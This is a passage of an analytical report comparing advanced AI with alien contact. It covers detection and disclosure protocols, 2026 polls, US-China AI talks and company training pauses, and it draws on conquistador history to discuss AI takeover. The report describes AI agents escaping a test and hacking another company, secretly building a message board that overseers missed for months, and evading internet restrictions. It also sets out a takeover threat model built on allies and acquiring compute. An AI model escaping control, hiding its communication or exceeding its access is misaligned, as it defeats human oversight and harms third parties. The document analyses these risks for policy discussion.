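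Loeb told BBC Science Focus that after the comet 3I/ATLAS appeared in 2025, he approached the United Nations about a committee to decide how to respond to interstellar objects. By his account, he got a lukewarm reply and a suggestion that the International Astronomical Union should do it. The union told him that setting up a committee would take two years, by which time the comet would have been well on its way out of the solar system. The officials were right not to treat a comet as an emergency, but a two-year wait would matter much more for AI if the forecasters who expect automated AI researchers in 2027 are anywhere near correct.

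Nobody has announced contact with aliens, so this evidence can't show what governments would do if someone did. It does suggest that Linney's Cabinet would have little prepared material to consult when it began its permanent session.

### What would count as detecting advanced AI?

The academy wrote its rules for astronomers, and the comparison with AI is this report's own. It fits poorly from the start, because whether a signal comes from alien technology has a yes-or-no answer, while AI researchers already disagree about whether AGI exists.

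A dispute from September 2026 illustrates the trouble. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions and that AI systems, until recently, mostly could not. On 3 September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what information the model keeps available. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test, meaning that its score had almost no room to improve. The foundation treated the lower score as the fair one for comparing companies, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

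Repeating the test wouldn't settle this, since both scores are genuine. An astronomer would distrust a signal that showed up only in the manufacturer's own receiver, because the receiver might have created it. But Astra did solve the puzzles, with help from the special harness. Whether that help should count depends on what the score is used for. Someone comparing Astra with a rival's model needs the same harness for both, while someone worried about what Astra can do in the world should probably look at its performance with the best tools available.

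The practical lesson is to agree on the test, and the tools allowed in it, before anyone has a score to defend. It would also help to stop expecting a single moment of detection, as astrobiologists largely have. A workshop of scientists, journalists and philosophers, reported by the Tokyo research institute ELSI, concluded that evidence of alien life is unlikely to arrive as one unambiguous discovery. Al Jazeera describes a NASA scale for such evidence that runs from a first sign associated with life to repeated, independent proof. Loeb has made a scale for interstellar objects that runs from zero, for a natural rock, to ten, for technology that may threaten humanity.

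A scale like this would suit AI rather well. Each grade could pair a specific ability, such as doing a month of research without help, with a specific precaution. People who disagree about what AGI means might still agree on whether a system had done the month of research.

### Who could check the claim?

It is easy to demand independent checks from astronomers because a signal from space will, as Wright puts it, "wash over the entire Earth", so others can listen for themselves once they know the frequency and where to point their telescopes. An advanced AI system, by contrast, runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so outsiders can test it only if the developer gives them access. The developer can also decide what they may publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted the evidence behind METR's estimate.

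OpenAI and Microsoft announced a partial remedy in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Under the announced terms, OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI, and the panel's decision could also end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to want someone else to check.

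This resembles the astronomers' first principle, but with two large gaps. The panel would act only after OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, so it could catch a false claim but could do nothing about a company that had built something extraordinary and kept quiet. The panel also came from a private contract, which the two companies can renegotiate without asking anybody else, so the 2025 terms are not a safe guide to later ones.

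The astronomers' rules have a similar bias, since they are mostly designed to prevent false alarms, which have been the usual problem in SETI. AI companies may have reasons to exaggerate their progress to investors and to hide it from rivals and regulators. A useful AI protocol would have to let outsiders start an inspection before a company announces an advance.

### Who announces it, and when?

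Astronomers can take months to check a signal from a distant star because the signal does nothing in the meantime. An AI system may already be writing software or using the internet while its developer works out how capable it is. Keeping the checks private until they are finished would be a poor rule for a dangerous system. Developers would do better to give a government or an outside evaluator early, confidential warning, even if some warnings turned out to be mistaken.

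The rule on publishing all the data would also work badly for AI. If a company published the weights of its best model, the numbers produced by training that make the system work, it would give its product to its rivals and possibly a weapon to criminals. It could still publish its test methods and results. Astronomers might have the same problem, because they are supposed to release any message they decode, and the declaration makes no exception for one that explains how to build something very dangerous.

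Protecting researchers is a good idea in both fields, but the threat may come from different people. The academy relies on employers to defend astronomers against online mobs. An AI researcher who wants to reveal a hidden danger may need protection from their employer, which someone outside the company would have to provide.

### Sharing and owning

Astronomers give up very little by following the SETI rules. A researcher who shares a signal gets help checking it and can still announce it first if it is real. Keeping it secret would bring suspicion, and another telescope might soon find the same signal. Most of these incentives are reversed for an AI company. It has spent a great deal of money on a system that others can't observe, and every detail it reveals may help a competitor catch up. This difference in incentives is the main obstacle to borrowing the SETI rules for AI, and better drafting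 won't remove it.

The contrast makes astronomy look a little better than it should, though. Boyle finds it hard to imagine China giving up such a political and military prize for the sake of cooperation. Douglas Vakoch, who runs METI International, which sends messages to nearby stars, told BBC Science Focus that on a hard-headed view of politics, countries would badly want a monopoly over whatever aliens told us. A government might keep its translation of a radio signal secret, even though nobody can own the signal itself. We don't know how governments would behave over a signal that contained new physics, because astronomers' good behaviour so far has been over candidate signals that turned out to be worth nothing.

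AI companies sometimes gain from openness, because customers may trust a product more if outsiders have tested it, so voluntary disclosure isn't hopeless. But companies will be most tempted to stop disclosing when they have a system far better than their rivals', which is also when other people would most want to know about it.

### Acting alone

The closest AI equivalent to answering the aliens is probably giving a powerful new system wide access to the world, by releasing it or letting it work without close supervision. A rule like the astronomers' would require companies to wait until international consultations had finished.

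Astronomers would lose little by waiting to reply to a signal. If it came from a star 1,000 light years away, a reply and the answer to it would take 2,000 years, so ten years of diplomacy beforehand would hardly matter. But an AI company that waited even one year might lose its market to a competitor that didn't. A no-release rule would therefore need to bind all the serious competitors at once. That would take international consultation, and the United Nations has no settled procedure for this even in the case of aliens.

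Another limit is that the declaration covers only replies to a confirmed signal. In a footnote, the academy excludes messages sent before anyone has detected anything. In 2017 METI International transmitted a tutorial in mathematics and science to Luyten's Star, about twelve light years away, in the hope of starting a conversation, and nothing in the new declaration would stop it from doing so again. Building a superintelligence is more like sending that first message than answering one, because there is no superintelligence to respond to until somebody decides to try to build one. A company that copied the astronomers' rules exactly would have to consult the world before releasing a superintelligence, but could build one without asking anybody.

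## How have the public and governments responded to AI so far?

Nobody has had to respond to a real announcement of alien contact, but voters, governments and AI companies have been responding to AI for years. In 2026 they had unusually good reasons to take it seriously. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) escaped from a test and hacked into another company, Hugging Face. By September, the heads of leading AI companies were asking for slower development of their own products.

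People who run the thought experiment have predicted four reactions. Russell expected widespread fear, or worse. In Hinton's story of the approaching fleet, rival states unite, and in Linney's story the government mobilises. The fourth reaction is denial, where people who have been warned act as if they hadn't been, like the sender of Russell's out-of-office reply.

Russell, Hinton and Linney predicted that aliens would provoke fear, unity and mobilisation, and they complain that AI hasn't. The absence of these reactions to AI wouldn't prove the predictions about aliens wrong. But how people have reacted to AI does help to show whether the third premise of the announced-arrival argument, that we are not mobilising for AI, is still true. The table shows these reactions as of 21 November 2026.

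| Prediction | What happened with AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread fear | Most Americans are worried, but there is no sign of panic | Half right |
| Unity between rival states | The United States and China are talking about AI risks while fighting over chips | Failed so far |
| Mobilisation | Voluntary rules in the United States, binding powers in the European Union, and enormous private spending on building AI | Failed for most governments |
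| Denial | Few Americans dismiss the danger, and experts disagree about how large it is | Cannot be judged |

### Worried, but not panicking

The best recent evidence on public opinion comes from American polls, so we can infer little from it about people elsewhere. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) covers a poll on the pace of AI by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press (AP) and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Reuters ran two polls with the research firm Ipsos. The Straits Times reported the September results in *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and CNA reported the October results in *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

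| Poll | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September, in Labow | 2,140 adults | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September, in The Straits Times | 1,277 adults | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| The same poll | 1,277 adults | Whether safe development or staying ahead of other countries matters more | 73% safe development, 23% staying ahead |
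| Reuters/Ipsos, to 5 October, in CNA | 3,526 registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk | 62% said it could |
| The same poll | 3,526 registered voters | Whether they support stricter government regulation of AI | 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans do |

CBS News polled 2,051 adults in mid-September and found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than end it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026)). They were hopeful about AI's effect on science but worried about its effect on jobs.

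The wording of the questions limits what we can learn from the answers. People who see a one-in-a-thousand chance of AI ending humanity can agree that it "could" do so, as can people who expect it to happen within ten years. The 62 per cent who agreed therefore don't all want the sort of effort people imagine making against an alien fleet. People can also say a slowdown would be good without thinking about what they would lose by it.

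Probably the most misleading result comes from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which made people choose between safety and staying ahead. Only 23 per cent put staying ahead first. When AP-NORC let people rate each aim separately, slightly under half said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China, according to the AP story in the Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said the same about keeping AI under human control. Many Americans apparently want the country to stay ahead, provided it can do so safely.

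These responses are much milder than the pandemonium Russell described. The share of voters who thought AI could endanger humankind was about the same in August 2025, almost a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a year of alarming news seems to have changed few minds on that question. But opposition to letting AI choose military targets grew from 49 to 57 per cent over the same period.

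In September, 39 per cent of Americans thought AI was having a bad effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, so the rise may not be real. Only 11 per cent called the effect good, and about half were unsure or didn't answer.

Much of the worry about AI also has little to do with superior intelligence. In the October poll, 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, more than said the same of foreign workers (74 per cent), large corporations (73 per cent) or illegal immigration (60 per cent). Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told AP that he worried mainly about job losses, including his own, although he also mentioned the killer robots in *Terminator*. His main fear fits Amodei's comparison of AI to a country of geniuses better than it fits a comparison to an alien invasion.

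### What worried people do

How people vote is a better test of their concern about AI than what they tell pollsters, because they can say AI is moving too fast without giving anything up. In the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). If each voter could choose only one issue, that leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including AI.

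AI did affect the elections through data centres. *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reports exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor, and large majorities opposed building one in their own community. This is consistent with the AP result, because voters can care about data centres but care more about grocery prices.

Opposition to a data centre is weak evidence that someone fears superintelligence. Neighbours complain about noise and electricity bills, and many would presumably object just as strongly if the computers weren't used for AI. Their opposition could still slow AI development, because developers need data centres to house their chips. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56 per cent of voters supported limits on building data centres, as did 43 per cent of Republicans.

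Voters who wanted action on AI itself had no obvious party to choose. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats to handle AI better and 21 per cent trusted the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. This may help to explain why widespread worry about AI has had little political effect. Theusch, a truck driver, told AP that he could do nothing to control AI and that it was going to evolve. He sounds resigned rather than in denial, and he is mostly right about how little influence he has.

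In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Americans seem to be responding to AI much as most of the people Anton and colleagues surveyed expected to respond to an alien craft in orbit, although the two samples are too different for a close comparison.

Some people who work on AI have acted on their concerns. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit his job because he feared that AI might be on course to wipe out humanity. This is only one case, but he gave up far more than someone who answers a survey.

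### Rivals who talk

The closest rival states have come to uniting over AI is an agreement between the United States and China. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the White House in September, their governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China, while China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue", according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his officials use "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind, so the American name doesn't show that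 either government is preparing for superintelligence in the usual sense.

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China aimed to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, but said nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences.

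Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They were very friendly and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

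The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, but he later said that no major military operation should begin without a human (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The second version is much weaker, because a single drone strike may not count as a major operation. Chinese state media reported more general remarks from Xi, who called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and make sure that it always remains under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

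Even the weaker promise is worth having, but neither government has said how it would check that the other was keeping it. A general could count as involved after approving an AI system's recommendation in two seconds, which is too little time to evaluate it. Park's worry about officials who act on advice they can't understand applies more strongly here than in most offices.

The countries are cooperating roughly as nuclear rivals did. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. They stayed enemies for decades, but the hotline lowered the chance that a misunderstanding would start a war. An AI incident channel could be useful in the same way, even if the two countries remain rivals.

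Hinton's alien fleet is a poor guide here because it threatens everyone from outside and no country can own it, whereas each government wants to have AI first. The fleet gives rivals a reason to join forces, but fear of AI can give them a reason to race. Bessent, for example, argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

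### Little law and a lot of talk

Trump has refused to slow AI down, usually arguing that the American industry would fall behind China's. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57 per cent of voters, including a third of Republicans, said his administration hadn't taken the risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54 per cent said the same of Congress.

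On 29 September he announced a voluntary accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The companies agreed to safety principles that include working with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. CNA points out that the accord states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply. The auditors could still be useful because a bad report might embarrass a company or frighten its customers, but a company willing to accept the embarrassment can ignore them.

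When asked about the president's record, a White House official pointed to a new task force and said its job was to make sure that America "continues to lead the world" on AI. Linney also imagined a task force, but his was supposed to prepare the country for the visitor.

Congress had not agreed on any law to limit AI before its members left to campaign for the midterms. The United Nations has done no better at making rules. According to AP, Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council on 23 September about the dangers of the technology they are building. They are responsible for much of the risk, but their briefing doesn't oblige any country to act. In Linney's story, by contrast, the UN is assembling emergency commissions within the hour.

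The European Union is the main exception. In August 2026, the European Commission gained powers under the EU's AI Act to enforce rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The White House accord has no such consequences. But the EU passed the law in 2024, so it was not responding to the summer's incidents, and the power to fine developers falls far short of an emergency effort.

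Most governments, then, have not mobilised for AI. They have paid it some attention but, outside Europe, have made very little law.

### The companies that pause and pay

AI companies have the most direct control over AI's arrival, and their response has been the strangest. Some of their staff signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

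*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, describes how OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents hacked Hugging Face. On 18 August the company said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also said it was holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. By its own account, OpenAI started that run on 28 August, and six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra.

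AI companies announced further pauses after the later incidents. In late September, OpenAI announced a wider pause in work on its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, AP and the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

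A company that pauses loses time in a very competitive market, so a pause is a more serious response than an essay or a signature. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and the August pauses were short. They look like an airline grounding its planes to fix a fault, which is sensible but doesn't mean the airline wants fewer flights.

Bilge takes the OpenAI pause as an admission that the company isn't ready for superintelligence, and adds that nobody is. A careful company would also stop after a serious failure, so the pause alone is weak evidence that OpenAI isn't ready. The failure itself supports Bilge's view better, because OpenAI's agents had built a secret message board inside the company and nobody there noticed for months. Bilge also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had broken up the team that assessed dangerous capabilities, though OpenAI denied this.

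While these companies were pausing and calling for a slower pace, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77 per cent from 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Data centres and their chips probably account for most of the increase, though some of the money will go on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

The people who have heard the warnings about advanced AI are also paying to speed up its arrival, which has no equivalent in the alien story. Some of those giving the warnings are among the spenders. Google and Meta signed the White House accord, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply computing power to the companies whose leaders want to slow down.

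A chief executive may want the whole industry to slow down and also believe that slowing down alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. In that case, the executive's public calls for coordination would be sincere and the company's continued spending on AI would be rational. The companies also couldn't solve the problem by themselves, however worried they were, so the case for governments to act would be stronger than if the companies were indifferent.

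### Denial or disagreement?

Hinton thinks people are in denial about what AI is. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he said they were insisting that humans are special, as people once did in response to Copernicus and Darwin. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also includes a reply from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, who said that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, not beings themselves.

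The disagreement between Hinton and Marcus doesn't settle whether people are in denial about the danger. Someone can agree with Marcus and still worry about a program that hacks companies, or agree with Hinton but might expect the new beings to be kind. The polls show that few Americans dismiss the danger outright. Trump's refusal to slow down isn't clearly denial either, because a person can accept that AI is dangerous and still think that losing to China is worse.

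It is also hard to call anyone's calm "denial" without knowing how large the danger is, and experts' estimates of it vary widely.

It is easier to test for a different kind of denial, in which people accept the danger but act as if they didn't. An official who privately puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent and supports nothing beyond a voluntary accord might be an example. But polls of the public don't measure what officials privately believe.

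### Failure or restraint?

Governments' modest response may be a failure to face the danger. AI agents have already broken out of a company's control and attacked another company. Most American voters think AI could threaten humankind, and majorities in both main parties want stricter regulation. Even the leaders of the companies that would be restrained are asking for a slower pace, though industries more often resist restraint. If governments do so little under these conditions, it is hard to see what evidence short of a disaster would lead them to do more.

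The same response may instead be sensible restraint. The attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, and many experts put AGI decades away. A law that Congress wrote in a hurry might require the wrong tests, protect the largest companies from competition and be hard to repeal. A general slowdown in AI development could delay benefits. Governments that start with talks, auditors and incident channels can learn from them and do more later. On this view, the comparison with aliens is misleading because it makes ordinary caution look like cowardice.

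We can partly separate the two readings by looking at modest measures that would be useful whether advanced AI arrived in 2027 or 2050, such as the incident channel with China and the European Commission's powers to demand information. Uncertainty is a good reason not to have an emergency budget or a ban, but a poor reason for an American accord that states no consequences, or for having no law that requires the kind of outside checks Anthropic and OpenAI have already promised to accept.

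Restraint therefore explains part of the record, but not its weakest part. Defenders of the American government can reply that only a few months have passed since the summer's incidents, that legislatures are always slow, and that members of Congress were away for an election. These are fair excuses for inaction in October, but they get weaker with every month that Congress passes nothing after the election.

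## What can past meetings between unequal societies tell us?

Stephen Hawking warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens might turn out as badly for us as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. We have no record of a meeting with aliens or with a superintelligence, so people who want evidence about contact tend to look at the many recorded meetings between societies with very different technology.

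Carl Sagan had objected to this kind of reasoning thirty years earlier. In *Cosmos* (1980), he suggested that our fear of aliens might be a projection of our own backwardness and a sign of guilt about what stronger societies had done to weaker ones. He thought a civilisation that lasted long enough to travel between the stars would have had to learn to live with itself and with others. He also described a friendly first meeting between a French expedition and the Tlingit people of Alaska in 1786.

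Sagan was right that conquistadors' motives are a poor guide to those of aliens. But Hawking's warning doesn't depend entirely on motives, since smallpox killed people whatever the Spaniards wanted. Sagan's reason for optimism also applies poorly to AI, which won't have survived thousands of years of its own history by the time we meet it. History may be more useful on the narrower question of how a small group with better tools can come to dominate a much larger one.

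### Three conquests

Kokotajlo (2020) addressed this question in an essay for AI Impacts that described three campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Within two and a half years he had taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of more than 200,000 people. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush, although the Spanish needed another forty years to secure the region. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513.

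Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it has a tiny share of the world's resources, knows very little at the start, is bitterly divided, and has only somewhat better technology and cunning than its opponents. He thought this made a takeover by a small AI less implausible than people sometimes assume, and argued that an AI starting out in one laboratory would not need godlike powers to win. He also said that he was not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

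The cases are relevant to AI only if the causes of the conquistadors' success could also help an AI, so we have to consider each cause separately.

### Disease

Several readers told Kokotajlo that he had underrated disease. He added a caveat that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long history books. In comments on his essay, he pointed out that smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés did, that it struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Cortés still had to fight his way into Tenochtitlan against an enormous army. Afonso had no help from an epidemic.

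The historian Matthew Restall gives disease a larger role. In an extract from his *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, published by Far Outliers as *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he lists disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes of Spanish success. He says the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing.

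Kokotajlo's reply works better for Mexico than for Peru. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Afonso's success doesn't settle the matter either, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires.

Disease helped the Spaniards in a way that has no close counterpart in AI. They hadn't planned this advantage, didn't understand it and couldn't have used it on purpose in the same way. A hostile AI might help somebody design a pathogen, but that would be a deliberate attack, which people could try to detect and prevent.

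### Local allies

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors by the final assault on Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 per cent of his force. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, Dyck (2024) reviews eight recent books on the conquests and calls it misleading to ask how a few Spaniards defeated vast empires. In one of those books, Stefan Rinke treats the fall of the city as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region, some of whom found the Spaniards useful and so joined them.

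Historians disagree about who was using whom in the alliances between the Spaniards and local peoples. Restall now thinks that even the phrase "native allies" gives the Spaniards too central a role, since local leaders often made the alliances. But *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) stresses how much force was involved. The Tlaxcalans, who became Cortés's most important partners, made peace after he had burned more than ten of their villages. They already hated the Aztecs and couldn't risk a second powerful enemy.

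This correction to the old story supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as a mostly diplomatic process, in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. He thinks an AI takeover could begin as a conflict between two groups of people, one of which has AI advisers. That group would win, and the advisers would somehow end up in charge.

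The Tlaxcalans' experience is probably the best warning in this story. They allied with the Spanish against an old enemy, and by 1521 their choice seemed to have worked. According to Rinke, some peoples' lives improved for a while, but the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region. A government's reliance on AI to defeat a rival might also work well until the rival is gone, although the government could at least test the AI beforehand, which the Tlaxcalans could not do with the Spanish.

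### Weapons and ships

Guns mattered less than most people imagine. Restall explains that the Spaniards had few of them, powder became too damp to fire in humid weather, and a man with a gun was lucky to fire one shot before he had to use it as a club. He gives most of the credit to the steel sword, which was longer and less brittle than the Aztecs' obsidian weapons. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a Times Higher Education reviewer thought Restall's case was weaker when he disputed that Spanish weapons were generally superior.

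Townsend defines technology much more broadly, including horses, armour, navigation and printing. She particularly emphasizes ships. Seven arrived with men and supplies in mid-1520, after the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of Tenochtitlan, and three more came early the next year. Many of his allies left him after a serious defeat but, according to Cortés, returned after news came of another ship.

People deciding whether to back Cortés could see that more Spaniards kept coming, and that killing those already there might not end the war. Kokotajlo is right that Spain sent only a tiny part of its strength, but this is an important correction to his claim that the conquerors more or less completed the conquest without support from home.

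An AI's closest equivalent to those ships would be a way to get more computers and money. A system that can buy machines, or copy itself onto stolen ones, has reserves that its opponents can't easily count. Without them, it is more like 500 men stranded inland. So people worried about a takeover have good reason to control who can use large amounts of computing power, even if they don't know what the system would do with it.

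### Organisation and experience

Kokotajlo didn't think better equipment was enough to explain the conquests. He asked readers to imagine that Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and left. He doubted that they would have conquered Mexico, despite their better local knowledge. He guessed that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic skill, which the conquerors had gained from earlier conquests. For example, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast.

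Townsend's evidence suggests that the Aztecs were well organised but had little information about the Europeans. Their ruler, Moctezuma, had the coast watched after the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517. He sent painters to record how many men, horses and boats there were, and later had messengers follow the Spaniards' march inland. But when he asked priests and scholars to search their libraries for mentions of the strangers, they found almost nothing. Meanwhile, Europeans were printing reports about the Americas, and in 1520 the artist Albrecht Dürer admired Aztec treasures on display in Brussels, over a year before Tenochtitlan fell.

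AI has a similar advantage, because language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, while even their developers struggle to explain how the models reach an answer. We would be in Moctezuma's position in one respect, since we have no written account of how people dealt with a superintelligence.

Kokotajlo's essay overstates the evidence for the conquerors' exceptional cunning. His best example is Cortés taking Moctezuma hostage in his own palace and ruling the city through him for months. Townsend argues that Cortés was probably a guest for most of that time, and arrested Moctezuma only in April 1520, in desperation, after a larger Spanish force had landed to arrest Cortés. Cortés had a legal motive to claim that Moctezuma had surrendered early, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. Cortés may therefore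 have invented or exaggerated some of the brilliant strategy in the record.

The conquerors also fought one another constantly, and Kokotajlo wondered why local rulers hadn't exploited this. The Aztecs did try, rising up when they saw that the Spaniards had split and driving Cortés out of the city with heavy losses. He recovered because he had won over the men sent to arrest him and still had somewhere to retreat to. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, notes that comparing AI with Cortés assumes, among other things, that several AIs will compete and that some will expect to become weaker relative to the rest. Such an AI might gamble early, as Cortés did when he had little left to lose.

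### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considered whether he had simply chosen the most spectacular successes, but denied it, partly because he hadn't heard of Afonso until the morning he began writing. He had predicted from the other two cases that a third would exist, then looked for one and found Afonso. But a search for famous conquerors doesn't show how often attempts at conquest failed.

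Kokotajlo also wrote that the conquistadors' record was not one of many failures and a few successes. But Restall, in a book published long before the essay, says that failures outnumbered successes. His examples include early attempts on Yucatán, campaigns in the mountains of Oaxaca and a journey into Amazonia. Asked about failures after his talk, Kokotajlo estimated that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

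The failures don't refute the claim that a small force can occasionally succeed. They may not be reassuring either, because a society has to survive every attempt. If ten expeditions each have a 10 per cent chance of success and their results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Townsend thinks the Spaniards came close to disaster several times but that some expedition was bound to defeat the Aztecs eventually. If many companies build powerful AI systems, a low risk from each one could add up in the same way, though real attempts wouldn't be independent, because each failure would give the defenders a chance to learn.

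### Perry in Edo Bay

Some scholars have wondered whether the Aztecs, with better luck, might have modernised as Japan did in the nineteenth century. Townsend finds this unbelievable. Japan is still a useful second case because it faced a stronger visitor and remained independent.

On 8 July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived at the entrance to Edo Bay, near modern Tokyo, with four ships and a letter demanding that Japan open its ports to American trade. Japan had kept most foreigners out for over two centuries, but it allowed Dutch traders at Nagasaki, and they had warned officials that Perry was coming. Michaud, a retired American diplomat who has chaired working groups on SETI, used this case to imagine contact with aliens only about a century ahead of us.

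Perry threatened to destroy the Japanese if they fought, and fired blank shots from his 73 guns. He left, promising to return for an answer, and came back in February 1854 with ten ships and 1,600 men. After a month of talks he got a treaty. Michaud reports no casualties and concludes that a meeting between technological unequals needn't lead to war, because the Americans used their weapons to intimidate and the Japanese insisted, through ceremony, on being treated as equals.

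Michaud's conclusion is fair, but the peace depended on Japan giving way, and the Americans had made clear what would happen if it didn't. The Japanese defenders had stretched screens in front of their forts, apparently to hide how weak they were, but the Americans discovered the trick with a telescope. People might have similar trouble bluffing an AI that can read their emails.

Perry made mistakes too. He believed he had reached an agreement with the emperor's representatives and didn't understand that the shogun, a military ruler, governed the country. The two sides had to use Dutch as a common language. A more powerful visitor can therefore badly misunderstand the people it deals with, which may be as dangerous for them as hostility.

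### What it cost Japan to adapt

Most of Japan's response came after the treaty, where Michaud's account ends. In 1856 the shogun's government opened an Institute for the Study of Barbarian Books, building on more than a century of Japanese scholarship on Dutch texts. After 1868 a new government replaced the feudal domains with prefectures, introduced compulsory schooling and conscription, and sent leading ministers abroad for almost two years to study how other countries worked. Japan adopted a constitution in 1889 and defeated Russia in a war in 1905.

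The government that had received Perry opened the institute, but it fell before the later reforms began. When its chief councillor asked the country's lords how to answer the American letter, they saw that he didn't know. Further treaties in 1858 exempted foreigners from Japanese courts and limited Japan's control of its tariffs. In 1860 assassins killed the official most responsible for these treaties. Prices rose, and in 1868 the shogun's opponents overthrew his government and won a civil war. The samurai, Japan's warrior class, then lost their stipends and their right to wear swords, and a rebellion by some of them in 1877 killed thousands of people. Japan had also used gunboats to force a treaty on Korea in 1876, much as Perry had done to Japan.

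| | Mexico, 1519–21 | Japan, 1853–54 |
|---|---|---|
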